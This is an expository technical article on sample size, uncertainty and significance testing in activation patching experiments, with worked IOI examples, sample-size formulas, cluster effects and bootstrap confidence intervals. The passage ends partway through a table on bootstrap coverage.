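# Sample Size, Uncertainty and Significance Testing in Activation Patching

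## What a patching experiment estimates

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network cause a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves its activations, the intermediate numbers computed between input and output. They then run the network on a second input, overwrite one activation with the saved value, and measure how much the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms trained networks have learned. People mostly apply it to transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models.

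Published results are usually averages over a set of prompts, which might contain eight prompts or 500. A different set would have given a different average, which raises the usual statistical questions of how far off the average could be and whether the effect would hold on new prompts. We begin with a single case, where there is no averaging.

### One prompt pair

The standard example is the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, does this in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Later work on patching often uses the same task and model.

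TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a tutorial for a software library of that name, patches one IOI prompt pair. The clean prompt opens with "After John and Mary went to the store" and goes on "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the right next word is "John". The corrupted prompt has "John" in place of the second "Mary", which makes "Mary" the right answer. Everything else stays the same. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the procedure into three runs:

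1. Clean run: the model processes the clean prompt, and the experimenter saves the activations.
2. Corrupted run: the model processes the corrupted prompt, and the experimenter records the output.
3. Patched run: the model processes the corrupted prompt again, with one activation replaced by its value from the clean run.

A language model computes a number called a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The output's score here is the logit difference, which is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this metric most when metrics disagree. It cancels out anything that raises both logits equally, such as the model's general expectation of a name at that point, and it detects partial effects that don't change the top answer.

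On the clean prompt the logit difference is 4.276, which amounts to odds of about 72 to 1 for "John" over "Mary". On the corrupted prompt it is −2.738, about 15 to 1 the other way. The whole distance between the two runs is therefore 7.014, and recovery expresses a patch as a share of that distance:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If a patch raises the logit difference from −2.738 to 1.5, its recovery is (1.5 + 2.738) / 7.014 = 0.60. A patch that changes nothing scores 0, and one that fully restores the clean behaviour scores 1. A negative score means that the patch pushed the model further towards the wrong name, and a score above 1 means that the logit difference in favour of the right name is larger in the patched run than in the clean run.

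Each patch tests one component, so to search the model, the notebook runs a sweep, repeating the patched run for every layer and token position. It patches the residual stream, the running total at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. With 12 layers and 17 tokens (counting a marker at the start of the text), the sweep takes 204 patched runs and produces 204 recovery values. The heatmap familiar from interpretability papers shows these values as coloured cells, with layers on one axis and positions on the other.

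Nearly all the colour in this heatmap is in two columns. In the early layers, only the second "Mary" matters, because the two prompts differ only there. Then attention heads (the units that move information between positions) in layers 7 and 8 carry the information to the last token, where the model uses it to predict the name.

### From one pair to the whole task

None of those 204 numbers is uncertain, because the weights, the two prompts and the patched activation determine the output. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) points out that there is no further randomness inside the network. A second run gives the same numbers, apart from rounding in the hardware.

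Repeating a run on the same prompts adds no evidence about other prompts, though a table of "five seeds" can suggest that it does. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) looks for the attention heads in a small model, Pythia-410M, that respond to how often two symbols occur in a prompt. Under three of the paper's four rules for ordering the symbols, the counts determine the prompt completely. All five runs therefore selected the same heads, and the paper does not treat that agreement as a test of stability over new prompts. When it compares selection methods, it gives a prompt-based confidence interval only for the fourth rule, which shuffles the symbols at random.

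Nobody much cares about this one bottle of milk, though. The interesting claim is that some component matters for the IOI task, and the task is a population of sentences. Wang and colleagues defined theirs by a recipe: 15 sentence templates, filled with random names, places and items. *Causality is Key* uses the statistical term estimand for what a claim of this kind needs, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defining it as "the precise quantity a method targets". For patching, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the estimand as a mean:

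μ = E[S(component, clean, corrupted)]

S is the patching effect of the component on one prompt pair, and the expectation E averages it over the whole population of pairs. (They define S by patching a corrupted activation into the clean run, the reverse of the IOI example above, but the form of the mean is the same.) An experiment on n pairs supplies only the sample average:

μ̂ = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) / n

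The mean effect μ is fixed and unknown. The estimate μ̂ is known, and another sample would have changed it.

Researchers have to state the population, because μ is undefined without it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results do not extend beyond the prompt distribution used to obtain them. Ten thousand prompts from 15 templates would give a very precise estimate of the mean effect for those templates, but would not show what the model does with IOI sentences that have a different structure.

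### Why two studies of the same task can disagree

Two groups can follow the same procedure and get different averages because they sampled different names and templates for their prompts. This sampling error shrinks as the number of independent prompt pairs grows. Confidence intervals and significance tests mostly address this source of disagreement.

Changing the metric, the corruption or the direction of patching changes μ itself, so adding prompts won't reconcile the results. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the effect of direction with a component C that fires only when A and B both carry the right signal. Patching a corrupted A into the clean run breaks the behaviour, but patching a clean A into the corrupted run does nothing because B is still wrong. Both measurements are correct, although A's effect is large in the first experiment and zero in the second.

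Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of corruption affected which attention heads patching identified in GPT-2 small, averaging over 500 IOI prompts. They either swapped the repeated name for the other name or added random noise to the model's internal representation of the repeated name. With probability as the metric, patching with the swap identified three of the four heads known to steer attention away from the repeated name, and neither of the two known to detect the repetition. With noise, it identified two of the four steering heads and one of the two detection heads.

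With several pairs, "recovery" can refer to more than one estimand. For example, a patch might gain 3 logits in one pair, where the clean and corrupted runs differ by 6, and 1 logit in another, where they differ by only 0.5. The separate recoveries are 0.5 and 2.0, and their mean is 1.25. Dividing the total gain by the total gap instead gives 4 / 6.5 = 0.62. Asiaee's definition cuts each recovery off at 0 and 1 before averaging, which gives 0.75. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports the same problem with real data. It scored a whole circuit for the IOI task by the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit reproduced. Averaging the per-prompt percentages gave substantially higher scores than dividing the averages, and a few single prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Dividing the averages is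 safer because one pair with a tiny gap cannot then dominate the result, but in either case a paper should state which method it used.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of patching a component includes its interactions with other components. In the IOI circuit, these interactions hide the effects of some heads and inflate those of others. Even after the design is settled, a precise estimate of μ still combines the component's own effect with these interactions.

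**Gradient approximation.** Exact patching requires a separate intervention for every component on every prompt. Attribution patching takes less computation because it estimates every effect from one backward pass (the computation that yields gradients). It multiplies the gradient of the metric by the difference between the two activations, which assumes that the metric keeps changing at the rate measured at the start of the replacement. The estimate is wrong where the true response is nonlinear. Averaging over more prompts then brings the estimate closer to the mean of the approximation, which may differ from μ.

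The size of the approximation error depends heavily on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared approximate with exact effects in two robot-control models and found a correlation of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5. For the IOI task, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) treats GPT-2 as a case where the approximation is already accurate and Pythia-410M as one where theory predicts large errors. A few components can also account for most of the error. In a GPT-2 experiment in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of it. This is a good reason to use exact patching for at least the components that a paper's claims rest on. The approximation can also add to sampling error, since Méloux and colleagues found that gradient scores vary more across prompts, relative to their mean,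 than exact effects do.

### The statistical vocabulary

The standard deviation measures how widely individual values spread around their mean. Computing it from a sample means squaring each value's distance from the sample mean, adding up the squares, dividing by n − 1 and taking the square root.

The standard error measures how much the sample mean would vary from one sample to the next. For n independent values, it is the standard deviation divided by √n, so halving it takes four times as many prompts.

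TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, another tutorial for the same library, lists the logit differences of unpatched GPT-2 small on eight IOI prompts: 3.337, 3.202, 2.709, 3.797, 1.720, 5.281, 2.601 and 5.767. Their mean is 3.552 and their standard deviation is 1.37, so the formula gives a standard error of 1.37 / √8 = 0.48. Wang and colleagues got a mean of 3.56 with 100,000 prompts. The close match looks like luck, since a difference of around half a logit would be unremarkable with only eight prompts.

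Part of this variation, however, comes from how the prompts were constructed. The eight prompts are four sentences, each in two versions with the names exchanged, so they are not eight independent draws. The model favours some names whatever the sentence (the tutorial mentions a built-in preference for "John" over "Mary"), so one version tends to score high and the other low. Averaging the two versions of each sentence cancels most of this effect. The four averages are 3.27, 3.25, 3.50 and 4.18, with a standard deviation of 0.44 and a standard error of 0.44 / √4 = 0.22, less than half the earlier figure. The data are the same, but the unit of sampling is now the sentence rather than the prompt. Four hand-picked sentences are too few to rely much on either standard error, but the example shows why the matched pair is the natural unit in patching, because the version with the names exchanged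 is also the corrupted version of each prompt.

When the null hypothesis is that a component's mean effect is zero, the p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the one observed, assuming that hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the component does nothing. It also does not measure the size of the effect, because with enough prompts even a mean effect of a hundredth of a logit will produce a tiny p-value.

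A false positive is a component that is classified as active when its true mean effect is zero. Researchers commonly reject the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05. With that threshold, a valid test produces false positives for at most 5% of the components that have no mean effect, on average.

A false negative is a real effect that the test misses. Suppose a component's effects average 0.30 logits in the sample, with a standard deviation of 1.2. With 36 prompt pairs, the standard error is 0.20 and p is about 0.14, so the component fails the test. With 100 pairs and the same average and standard deviation, the standard error is 0.12 and p is about 0.014, so it passes.

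## How many prompts are needed

A few prompts are enough to measure a component's effect if it is nearly the same on every prompt, but many more are needed if it varies a lot. For n independent prompt pairs whose effects have standard deviation σ, an approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 1.96·σ/√n, on either side of the sample mean.

Suppose a researcher wants the half-width of that interval to be a fraction r of the mean effect μ, so that 1.96·σ/√n = r·|μ|. Solving for n, with the coefficient of variation CV in place of σ/|μ|, gives

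n = (1.96 · CV / r)²

For a precision of ±10%, r is 0.1. A CV of 0.5 then gives 9.8² = 96.04, which rounds up to 97 pairs, and a CV of 1 gives 19.6² ≈ 384.2, which rounds up to 385 pairs. A precision of ±5% at a CV of 0.5 also requires 385 pairs.

This is a standard formula in survey work. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives a version for a population of limited size N:

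n = 1.96² · N · CV² / (1.96² · CV² + (N − 1) · r²)

If a claim covers only the capitals of 195 countries, for example, a precision of ±10% at a CV of 1 requires 130 prompts rather than 385. For tasks built from templates and long lists of names, N is usually so large that the correction makes no difference.

Relative precision is a poor target when the mean effect is close to zero, as it is for most cells of a typical heatmap, because the CV becomes very large. A fixed half-width h in logits is a better target, and it requires n = (1.96·σ/h)² pairs. With a standard deviation of 1.2 logits, an interval of ±0.25 logits requires 89 pairs, whether the mean is 3 logits or zero.

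### How much effects vary in practice

Méloux and colleagues measured this spread in GPT-2 small. They computed the exact effect of every edge (a connection between two components) for each input and found that the standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean, a CV of about 0.5. With edge attribution patching (EAP), which approximates these effects using gradients, the CV often exceeded 1.

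Their paper is inconsistent about which task the 0.5 describes. The main text says they ran the exact computation only on IOI, but the caption of the accompanying plot names Greater-Than, a task in which the model has to produce a later year than the one in the prompt. A second plot in the appendix covers IOI, and the paper's list of limitations mentions both tasks. They probably ran both and didn't update the sentence that mentions only IOI. Either way, the 0.5 comes from one small model and at most two tasks, which use different metrics (logit difference for IOI and probability difference for Greater-Than).

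Taken at face value, these CVs mean that estimating an exact effect to within 10% takes about 97 prompt pairs, and estimating an EAP score that precisely takes 385 or more. The exact method still needs far more computation because it runs two forward passes per edge for each prompt pair. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so 97 prompt pairs require about 6.3 million passes. EAP scores every edge with two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, or 1,155 passes for 385 pairs, but its interval is around the mean of the approximation rather than the mean effect.

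For any other model or task, a researcher can run a pilot of 20 or 30 pairs and put its CV into the formula. This gives only a rough estimate of the required sample size. With 20 pairs and normally distributed effects, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.76 to 1.46 times the pilot's value. Since n depends on the square of the standard deviation, the required sample could be about twice the estimate.

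The pilot's CV is better computed from effects in logits than from per-pair recoveries, because a few pairs with a tiny gap between the clean and corrupted runs can inflate the CV and therefore the required sample size. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) traced extreme circuit scores to such gaps rather than to bad circuits. On one prompt the error score reached 20, while most prompts from the same template scored low.

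### Detecting an effect takes fewer prompts than measuring it

Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when a real effect of a given size exists. A researcher who only wants to know whether a component does anything needs power rather than a narrow interval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a sample-size formula for comparing language models on benchmarks. It carries over to patching, where each prompt pair also yields a difference. For a smallest effect of interest δ, a 5% two-sided test and 80% power,

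n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ²/δ² ≈ 7.85 · σ²/δ²

If δ is the mean effect itself, this becomes n ≈ 7.85·CV². The table compares this with the precision formula. The table's last column gives the sample size for a t-test, the usual test when the standard deviation is also estimated from the sample.

| CV | Pairs for ±10% | Pairs for 80% power, by the formula | Pairs for 80% power, t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
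| 0.5 | 97 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 385 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 1,537 | 32 | 34 |
| 5 | 9,604 | 197 | 199 |

The formula fails in the first row because its threshold of 1.96 is correct only if σ is known, and two prompts give a very poor estimate of σ. A t-test on two pairs has to use a threshold of 12.7, so its power is about 18% rather than 80%.

Even the t-test figure of five pairs assumes that effects are roughly normally distributed. An attention head that adds 1 logit on one prompt in ten and nothing on the rest has a mean effect of 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.3 and a CV of 3, so the formula gives 71 pairs. An experiment with five pairs has a 59% chance of showing no effect at all, and the researcher could not tell from those results that anything was missed. When the power formula gives only a handful of prompts, it is therefore sensible to set the sample size with the precision formula instead.

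Low power also explains why a nonsignificant result can mean so little. In the earlier example, a component had an average effect of 0.30 logits and a standard deviation of 1.2. If those are the true values, the CV is 4 and 80% power requires 126 pairs. An experiment with 36 pairs would detect the effect only about a third of the time, and one with 100 pairs about 70% of the time. Solving the formula for δ gives 2.80·σ/√n, the smallest effect that an experiment with n pairs can detect with 80% power. That is 0.56 logits for 36 pairs and 0.34 for 100.

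All these figures are for a single test with a sample size fixed in advance. Testing hundreds of cells requires a stricter threshold and therefore more prompts. More prompts are also needed for guarantees such as Hoeffding's bound, which assume only that the effects stay within a known range.

Paul Bogdan, a psychology and neuroscience postdoc who moved into interpretability, argued in a 2025 post that researchers in the field should not settle for p = .02. When studies have 80% power, only about a quarter of their significant p-values should fall between .01 and .05, so a result in that range suggests that the experiment was underpowered and reached significance by luck. Bogdan also cites replication attempts in psychology, where 74% of main effects with p at or below .005 replicated, against 28% of those between .005 and .05. Since prompts are usually easy to collect, he advises gathering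 more data and aiming for p < .001. Adding prompts until the p-value looks good produces extra false positives, so the cleanest approach is to fix a larger sample size, draw new prompts and report the result on those alone.

Bogdan thinks interpretability researchers almost certainly don't need formal power calculations. That seems right for a sweep over a few hundred cells of a small model, where running 500 prompts instead of 50 adds little compute. It is harder to accept for exact edge patching, which takes 65,000 forward passes per prompt.

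### Prompts that share a template or a name

The formulas so far assume independent prompts, but the prompts in most patching datasets aren't independent, because researchers write a few templates and fill each one many times. If a head responds strongly to one sentence structure, it will do so for every prompt with that structure, so the tenth such prompt adds little information beyond the first nine.

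Wu and colleagues found direct evidence that templates matter. They used a gradient-based method to find a separate circuit for each prompt in a subject-verb agreement task. In GPT-2 small, the prompts fell into two groups of templates, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups.

Statisticians measure this kind of dependence with the intra-cluster correlation ρ. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines it as the proportion of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters, which here are templates. With m prompts per template, the variance of the mean is larger than it would be for independent prompts by a factor called the design effect:

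design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·ρ

The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. Ten templates with ten prompts each and ρ = 0.5 have a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 100 prompts are equivalent to about 18 independent ones. Filling each template 100 times raises the total to 1,000 prompts but the effective size only to 19.8. The effective size cannot exceed the number of templates divided by ρ, which is 20 here. Fifty templates with two prompts each would be equivalent to about 67 independent prompts, with the same 100 runs.

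A small correlation also matters when the clusters are large. With ρ = 0.01, the design effect is 1.09 for ten prompts per template, but about 11 for 1,000. Uneven cluster sizes increase the design effect further. Stevenson's version of the formula replaces m with the average cluster size multiplied by 1 + c², where c is the coefficient of variation of the cluster sizes. If c is 0.5 in the example above, the 100 prompts give about as much information as 15 independent ones.

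Benchmarks for language models indicate how large the problem can be. Evan Miller computed standard errors for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. For MGSM, which has 250 math questions, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88.

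The figure of 18 applies if the ten templates represent IOI sentences in general. If the claim is only about those ten templates in equal shares, a repeat of the experiment would use the same ten, so only variation within templates adds sampling error. The standard error is then σ·√((1 − ρ)/n), and the 100 prompts give the same precision as 200 independent ones. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites Abadie and colleagues for the same point, that whether to adjust for clusters depends on how the researcher drew the sample and cannot be decided from correlation within clusters alone. A paper that quotes the narrower interval should therefore limit its claim to the templates it used. Even the wider interval is optimistic, because it treats the templates as a random draw from all possible sentences when researchers write them by hand.

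Bogdan recommends averaging the effects within each group and running a simple test on the averages. Suppose the effects in the example have a standard deviation of 1 logit. Treating the 100 prompts as independent gives a standard error of 0.10 and a 95% interval of ±0.20. The ten template averages have a standard deviation of about 0.74, so the standard error of their mean is 0.74/√10 = 0.23. With only ten values, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.26, and the interval becomes ±0.53.

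This method doesn't require an estimate of ρ, but planning the next experiment does. With equal-sized templates, let B be m times the variance of the template averages and W the average variance within a template. The estimate of ρ is then (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)·W). Here B is 5.5 and W is 0.5, so the estimate is 5 / 10 = 0.5.

Bogdan's warning applies to any data with levels, such as token positions within a response, responses to one prompt, or prompts within a task. In one demonstration, a simple classifier used a model's activations at a single token to identify which of 50 responses the token came from, with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 2% for guessing. Tokens from the same response are so similar that counting them as separate observations would greatly overstate the evidence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) follows the stricter practice,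 treating a prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them as one cluster. In one of its measurements, 195 prompt identifiers reduce to 75 clusters, and counting every row as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

Prompts that share a name also form clusters, and these cut across the templates because "Mary" may appear in prompts from all ten. The simplest remedy is to use each name only once. Dependence between prompts can also reduce the variance of the mean if the prompts are deliberately matched. For the eight TransformerLens prompts, grouped by sentence, ρ is about −0.8 and the design effect is about 0.2.

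With only a handful of templates, any method has too little data. *GYROval* reports a common minimum of about 50 clusters for the standard correction, and false positive rates of 8% to 12% for nominal 5% tests with 11 to 20 clusters. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which studies how models choose between two names during training, had only three or four groups of templates. It resampled templates first and then items within them, but treated the resulting intervals as too unreliable to report alone, so it also reported a second set that grouped prompts only by item.

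### An experiment repeated with 50 and 100 pairs

Another way to judge a sample size is to increase it and see whether the results change. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, which studies models that answer questions about images. Their images contain three objects in a row or column, and the questions ask things such as which colour is to the left of the red square. They patched activations from the run on one image into the run on another and measured the effect as the probability of the new answer minus that of the original answer. An earlier version of the study used 50 pairs per condition, and the later one used 100.

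They compared the effect at the peak layer in 132 cells, each a combination of experiment, model, image type and direction. The median change was 0.010, on a scale from −1 to 1. The two 95% intervals overlapped in 129 cells. They could test 119 cells for a difference. Five of these had p below .05, about as many as expected by chance, and none remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

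So the extra pairs did not overturn the study's conclusions. As evidence that 50 pairs are enough in general, though, the comparison is weaker than it looks:

- Thirteen of the 132 cells gained no new pairs at all, so agreement there was automatic.
- In some of the others, the 100 pairs included the original 50. Half of the data was then the same in both estimates.
- Intervals from 50 and 100 pairs should overlap about 99% of the time even when the two samples are entirely separate, provided they come from the same population. This holds for imprecise estimates too, because wide intervals overlap easily.

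The size of the changes is more informative. A median change of 0.010 suggests that effects in a typical cell had a standard deviation of only 0.1 or so across pairs. Many of these interventions flip the answer almost every time, and for those the precision formula would require few pairs. The results varied more when the researchers patched only the image regions containing the objects. The median change was then 0.044 in one model and 0.061 in the other, and the largest was 0.234. Changes of that size suggest a standard deviation of at least 0.4, which would put an interval of ±0.11 or more around an estimate from 50 pairs. Fifty pairs were therefore rather few for the object-region patches, though plenty for the steadier effects. All the pairs also came from the same image generators, so the comparison could not show how the effects would change with different images.

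### Keeping only the prompts that the model gets right

Cui and colleagues kept a pair only if the model answered both of its prompts correctly. This is a common filter, because a patch has nothing to restore if the model doesn't show the behaviour on the clean prompt. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models close brackets in code, likewise dropped clean prompts on which the model failed to predict the right token.

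Keeping only the pairs in which the model answers both prompts correctly reduces the sample size. If a model answers 80% of prompts correctly and its errors on the two prompts are independent, 64% of pairs remain, so getting 97 valid pairs requires generating about 152. At 50% accuracy, it requires 388. There may not be enough pairs to make up for the loss. Cui and colleagues could not get 100 valid pairs for Pixtral-12B, their least accurate model, and used 50.

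Filtering out the pairs that the model gets wrong also changes the estimand, from the mean effect over all pairs to the mean effect over pairs that the model gets right. Suppose a head contributes 1.0 logit on the 80% of pairs that pass the filter and 0.2 on the rest. The mean over all pairs is 0.84, but the filtered estimate converges to 1.0, and using more pairs won't bring it closer to 0.84. This is fine as long as the paper's claim is explicitly limited to pairs that the model gets right.

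How much the filter matters depends on the error rate. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) used a test set of 26,000 IOI prompts, of which GPT-2 small got 225 wrong, less than 1%. Dropping so few prompts will rarely change an average much, but it removes all the evidence about how the model goes wrong. On the same task, with average activations in place of the rest of the model, the circuits they tested gave the same answer as the full model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. On a harder test of multiple-choice science questions, one model got 38% of the examples wrong, so a filter would discard a large part of the population.

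To study a model's errors, researchers need enough errors as well as enough prompts. At GPT-2 small's error rate on IOI, collecting 97 errors takes about 11,200 prompts. Zhang and colleagues left out two other tasks because the models made only seven and five errors on the test sets, too few for a useful estimate.

A researcher can also sample successes and failures separately. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which examines why telling a model not to use a word can backfire, patched 250 prompts, 50 from each of five bins, with equal numbers of failures and successes where it had enough of both. This gives a reasonable sample of each outcome, but the unweighted average no longer estimates the average for the original population. For the head in the example above, an even split would give (1.0 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.60. Weighting the two averages by how often each outcome occurs gives the original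 average, 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84.

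## Bootstrap confidence intervals over prompts

An interval of ±1.96 standard errors suits a plain average of independent effects. Patching papers also report medians, ratios of averages and areas under layer curves, which have no simple formula for the interval. The same bootstrap procedure gives an interval for all of these. It uses the sampled prompt pairs as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from them.

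### The procedure

The most common version, the percentile bootstrap, has five steps:

1. Patch every component on each of the n prompt pairs, and store the effects in a table with one row per pair and one column per component.
2. Draw n rows at random with replacement, so that some pairs appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Recompute the mean effect, or whatever else the paper reports, from the drawn rows.
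4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the B results as the ends of a 95% interval.

Only step 1 runs the model. The rest is arithmetic on stored numbers. For 100 pairs, 204 cells and 10,000 resamples, this takes about 204 million multiplications and additions, which a laptop can do in a few seconds at most. The researcher has to save the effect on each pair, because a finished heatmap contains only averages, which can't be resampled. Circuit discovery is an exception, since the algorithm usually has to run again on each resample.

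Published choices of B vary widely. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, a patching study of how vision-language models read bar charts, used 5,000 resamples for their main comparisons and 500 for curves across layers. Cui and colleagues used 2,000, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* used 10,000 for most of its intervals. With 1,000 resamples, the random draws typically shift each end of the interval by about 0.08 standard errors, and with 10,000 by about 0.03. A larger B reduces this noise but adds no information about prompts.

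### Ten effects worked through

Suppose a researcher patches two attention heads, A and B, on the same ten prompt pairs and gets these invented effects, in logits:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| Head B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
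| A − B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

One resample might draw pairs 3, 6, 1, 6, 9, 2, 10, 7, 4 and 7. It contains pairs 6 and 7 twice, leaves out pairs 5 and 8, and gives head A a mean of 1.18. Over 10,000 resamples, head A's means have a standard deviation of about 0.21, which is the bootstrap estimate of the standard error. Their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, about 0.63 and 1.46, form the 95% confidence interval. The interval extends further above the mean than below it because pair 6 has a value of 2.7.

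With only ten pairs, this bootstrap interval is too narrow. The usual t interval runs from 0.49 to 1.51, so the bootstrap interval is about a fifth narrower. Resampling in effect divides by n rather than n − 1 when estimating the variance, and it does not account for the error in estimating a standard deviation from ten values. With 100 pairs, these two problems narrow the interval by less than 2%.

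### Comparing components on the same prompts

Head B's interval runs from about 0.40 to 1.07, and about two-thirds of it lies inside head A's. But A has the larger effect on all ten pairs, so this overlap doesn't mean the two heads can't be told apart.

The paired bootstrap resamples the differences in the bottom row of the table and gives an interval of about 0.22 to 0.39. Resampling the two heads separately gives −0.23 to 0.85, which includes zero. Most of the variation comes from prompts that raise or lower both effects together, such as pair 6, and subtracting within each pair removes that variation. The paired bootstrap is therefore the right choice for two components patched on the same prompts.

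Niu and colleagues used the bootstrap to compare two patches on 500 questions about charts. The charts in each pair differed in the height of one bar. They patched either the part of the image around the top of that bar or the body of the bar, which looked the same in both charts. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the mean recovery was 0.783 for the top and 0.328 for the body, a difference of 0.455 with a 95% interval of 0.430 to 0.478. They also report that the top had the larger effect for 94.6% of the questions, which can't be worked out from the interval alone.

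Drawing whole rows of the stored table extends the same idea to a complete heatmap. Each resample then uses the same prompt pairs for every cell, which preserves the correlations between cells. This affects the interval for any quantity that combines cells, such as the gap between two layers, the sum of a column or the position of the peak, but not the interval for a single cell. For areas under layer curves, Niu and colleagues computed the area for each question and then resampled questions. Resampling the points of a curve separately would have treated neighbouring layers as independent.

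The shaded bands on their layer curves are pointwise, meaning that each layer has its own 95% interval. Such intervals don't give 95% confidence that all the true means lie within them at once. In a heatmap with 204 cells, about ten of the 95% intervals will miss the true mean even if each is valid by itself.

### Prompts that come in groups

When prompts share a template, the cluster bootstrap draws templates with replacement and includes every prompt from each template drawn. Drawing individual prompts would wrongly treat them as independent, so *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* resamples "the cluster and never the row".

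In the earlier example with ten templates of ten prompts, treating the prompts as independent gave ±0.20, and a t interval on the ten template averages gave ±0.53. The cluster bootstrap gives about ±0.44, which corrects most of the error but is still too narrow because there are only ten templates to resample.

The same rule applies to repeated measurements of one prompt. *Semantic Gravity Wells* generated 16 answers to each prompt and resampled prompts. Its first version resampled individual answers, which the revised paper lists among the errors it corrects. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) tested two responses per source prompt in both directions, which gave four records per prompt, and its bootstrap resamples source prompts.

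Accounting for clustering doesn't always change the interval much. The 500 chart questions came from 417 charts, and when Niu and colleagues resampled charts, the interval for their main difference was 0.431 to 0.478, almost identical to the original. It could hardly have widened much, because no chart supplied more than two questions. Even if questions on the same chart had always given identical results, the standard error would have grown by only 15%. All the charts also came from one plotting template, and resampling charts doesn't vary the template.

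Some studies resample at two levels. *Semantic Apertures* (2026), which tests image encoders, resamples categories and the items within each category. When clusters are equal in size, resampling whole clusters is enough, because each cluster's average already includes the noise from its items. Resampling the items as well adds that noise again, which would widen the interval in the ten-template example by about 4%.

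### Skewed effects

For a skewed distribution, the percentile interval tends to sit too close to the bulk of the data. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap keeps the same resamples but reads off different percentiles:

percentile = Φ(z₀ + (z₀ ± 1.96) / (1 − a·(z₀ ± 1.96)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The minus signs give the lower end of the interval, and the plus signs give the upper end. The correction z₀ is the normal quantile of the share of resampled means that fall below the observed mean. For a mean, a = Σd³ / (6·(Σd²)^1.5), where d is each effect minus the sample mean. For head A, both z₀ and a are about 0.07, so BCa uses the 5.6th and 99.3rd percentiles of the resampled means. This moves the interval from 0.63–1.46 to about 0.69–1.59.

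The studentised bootstrap computes t* = (m* − m) / se* for each resample, where m is the original mean, and m* and se* are the resample's own mean and standard error. The 95% interval runs from m − q₉₇.₅·se to m − q₂.₅·se, where se is the original standard error and q₂.₅ and q₉₇.₅ are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the t* values. This works well for means of moderately skewed data. With very few pairs, the interval can become erratic, because a resample made up mostly of copies of similar effects has a standard error near zero and a very large t*.

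Taking logarithms is another option for effects that are always positive. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) computes the mean ± 1.96 standard errors in log space and converts the result back, which guarantees an interval above zero. This changes the estimand from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean, which for head A is 0.80 rather than 1.00. The method cannot be used for most sweeps, because many of their effects are zero or negative.

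### Where the bootstrap fails

A bootstrap resample can contain only values from the original sample. The head described earlier adds 1 logit on one prompt in ten and nothing on the rest, for a mean effect of 0.1. With five pairs, 59% of samples contain only zeros. Every resample of such a sample is also all zeros, so the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0 and excludes the true mean.

For this head, one can work out exactly how often the nominal 95% percentile interval contains the true mean:

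| Prompt pairs | Share of intervals that contain 0.1 |
|---|---|
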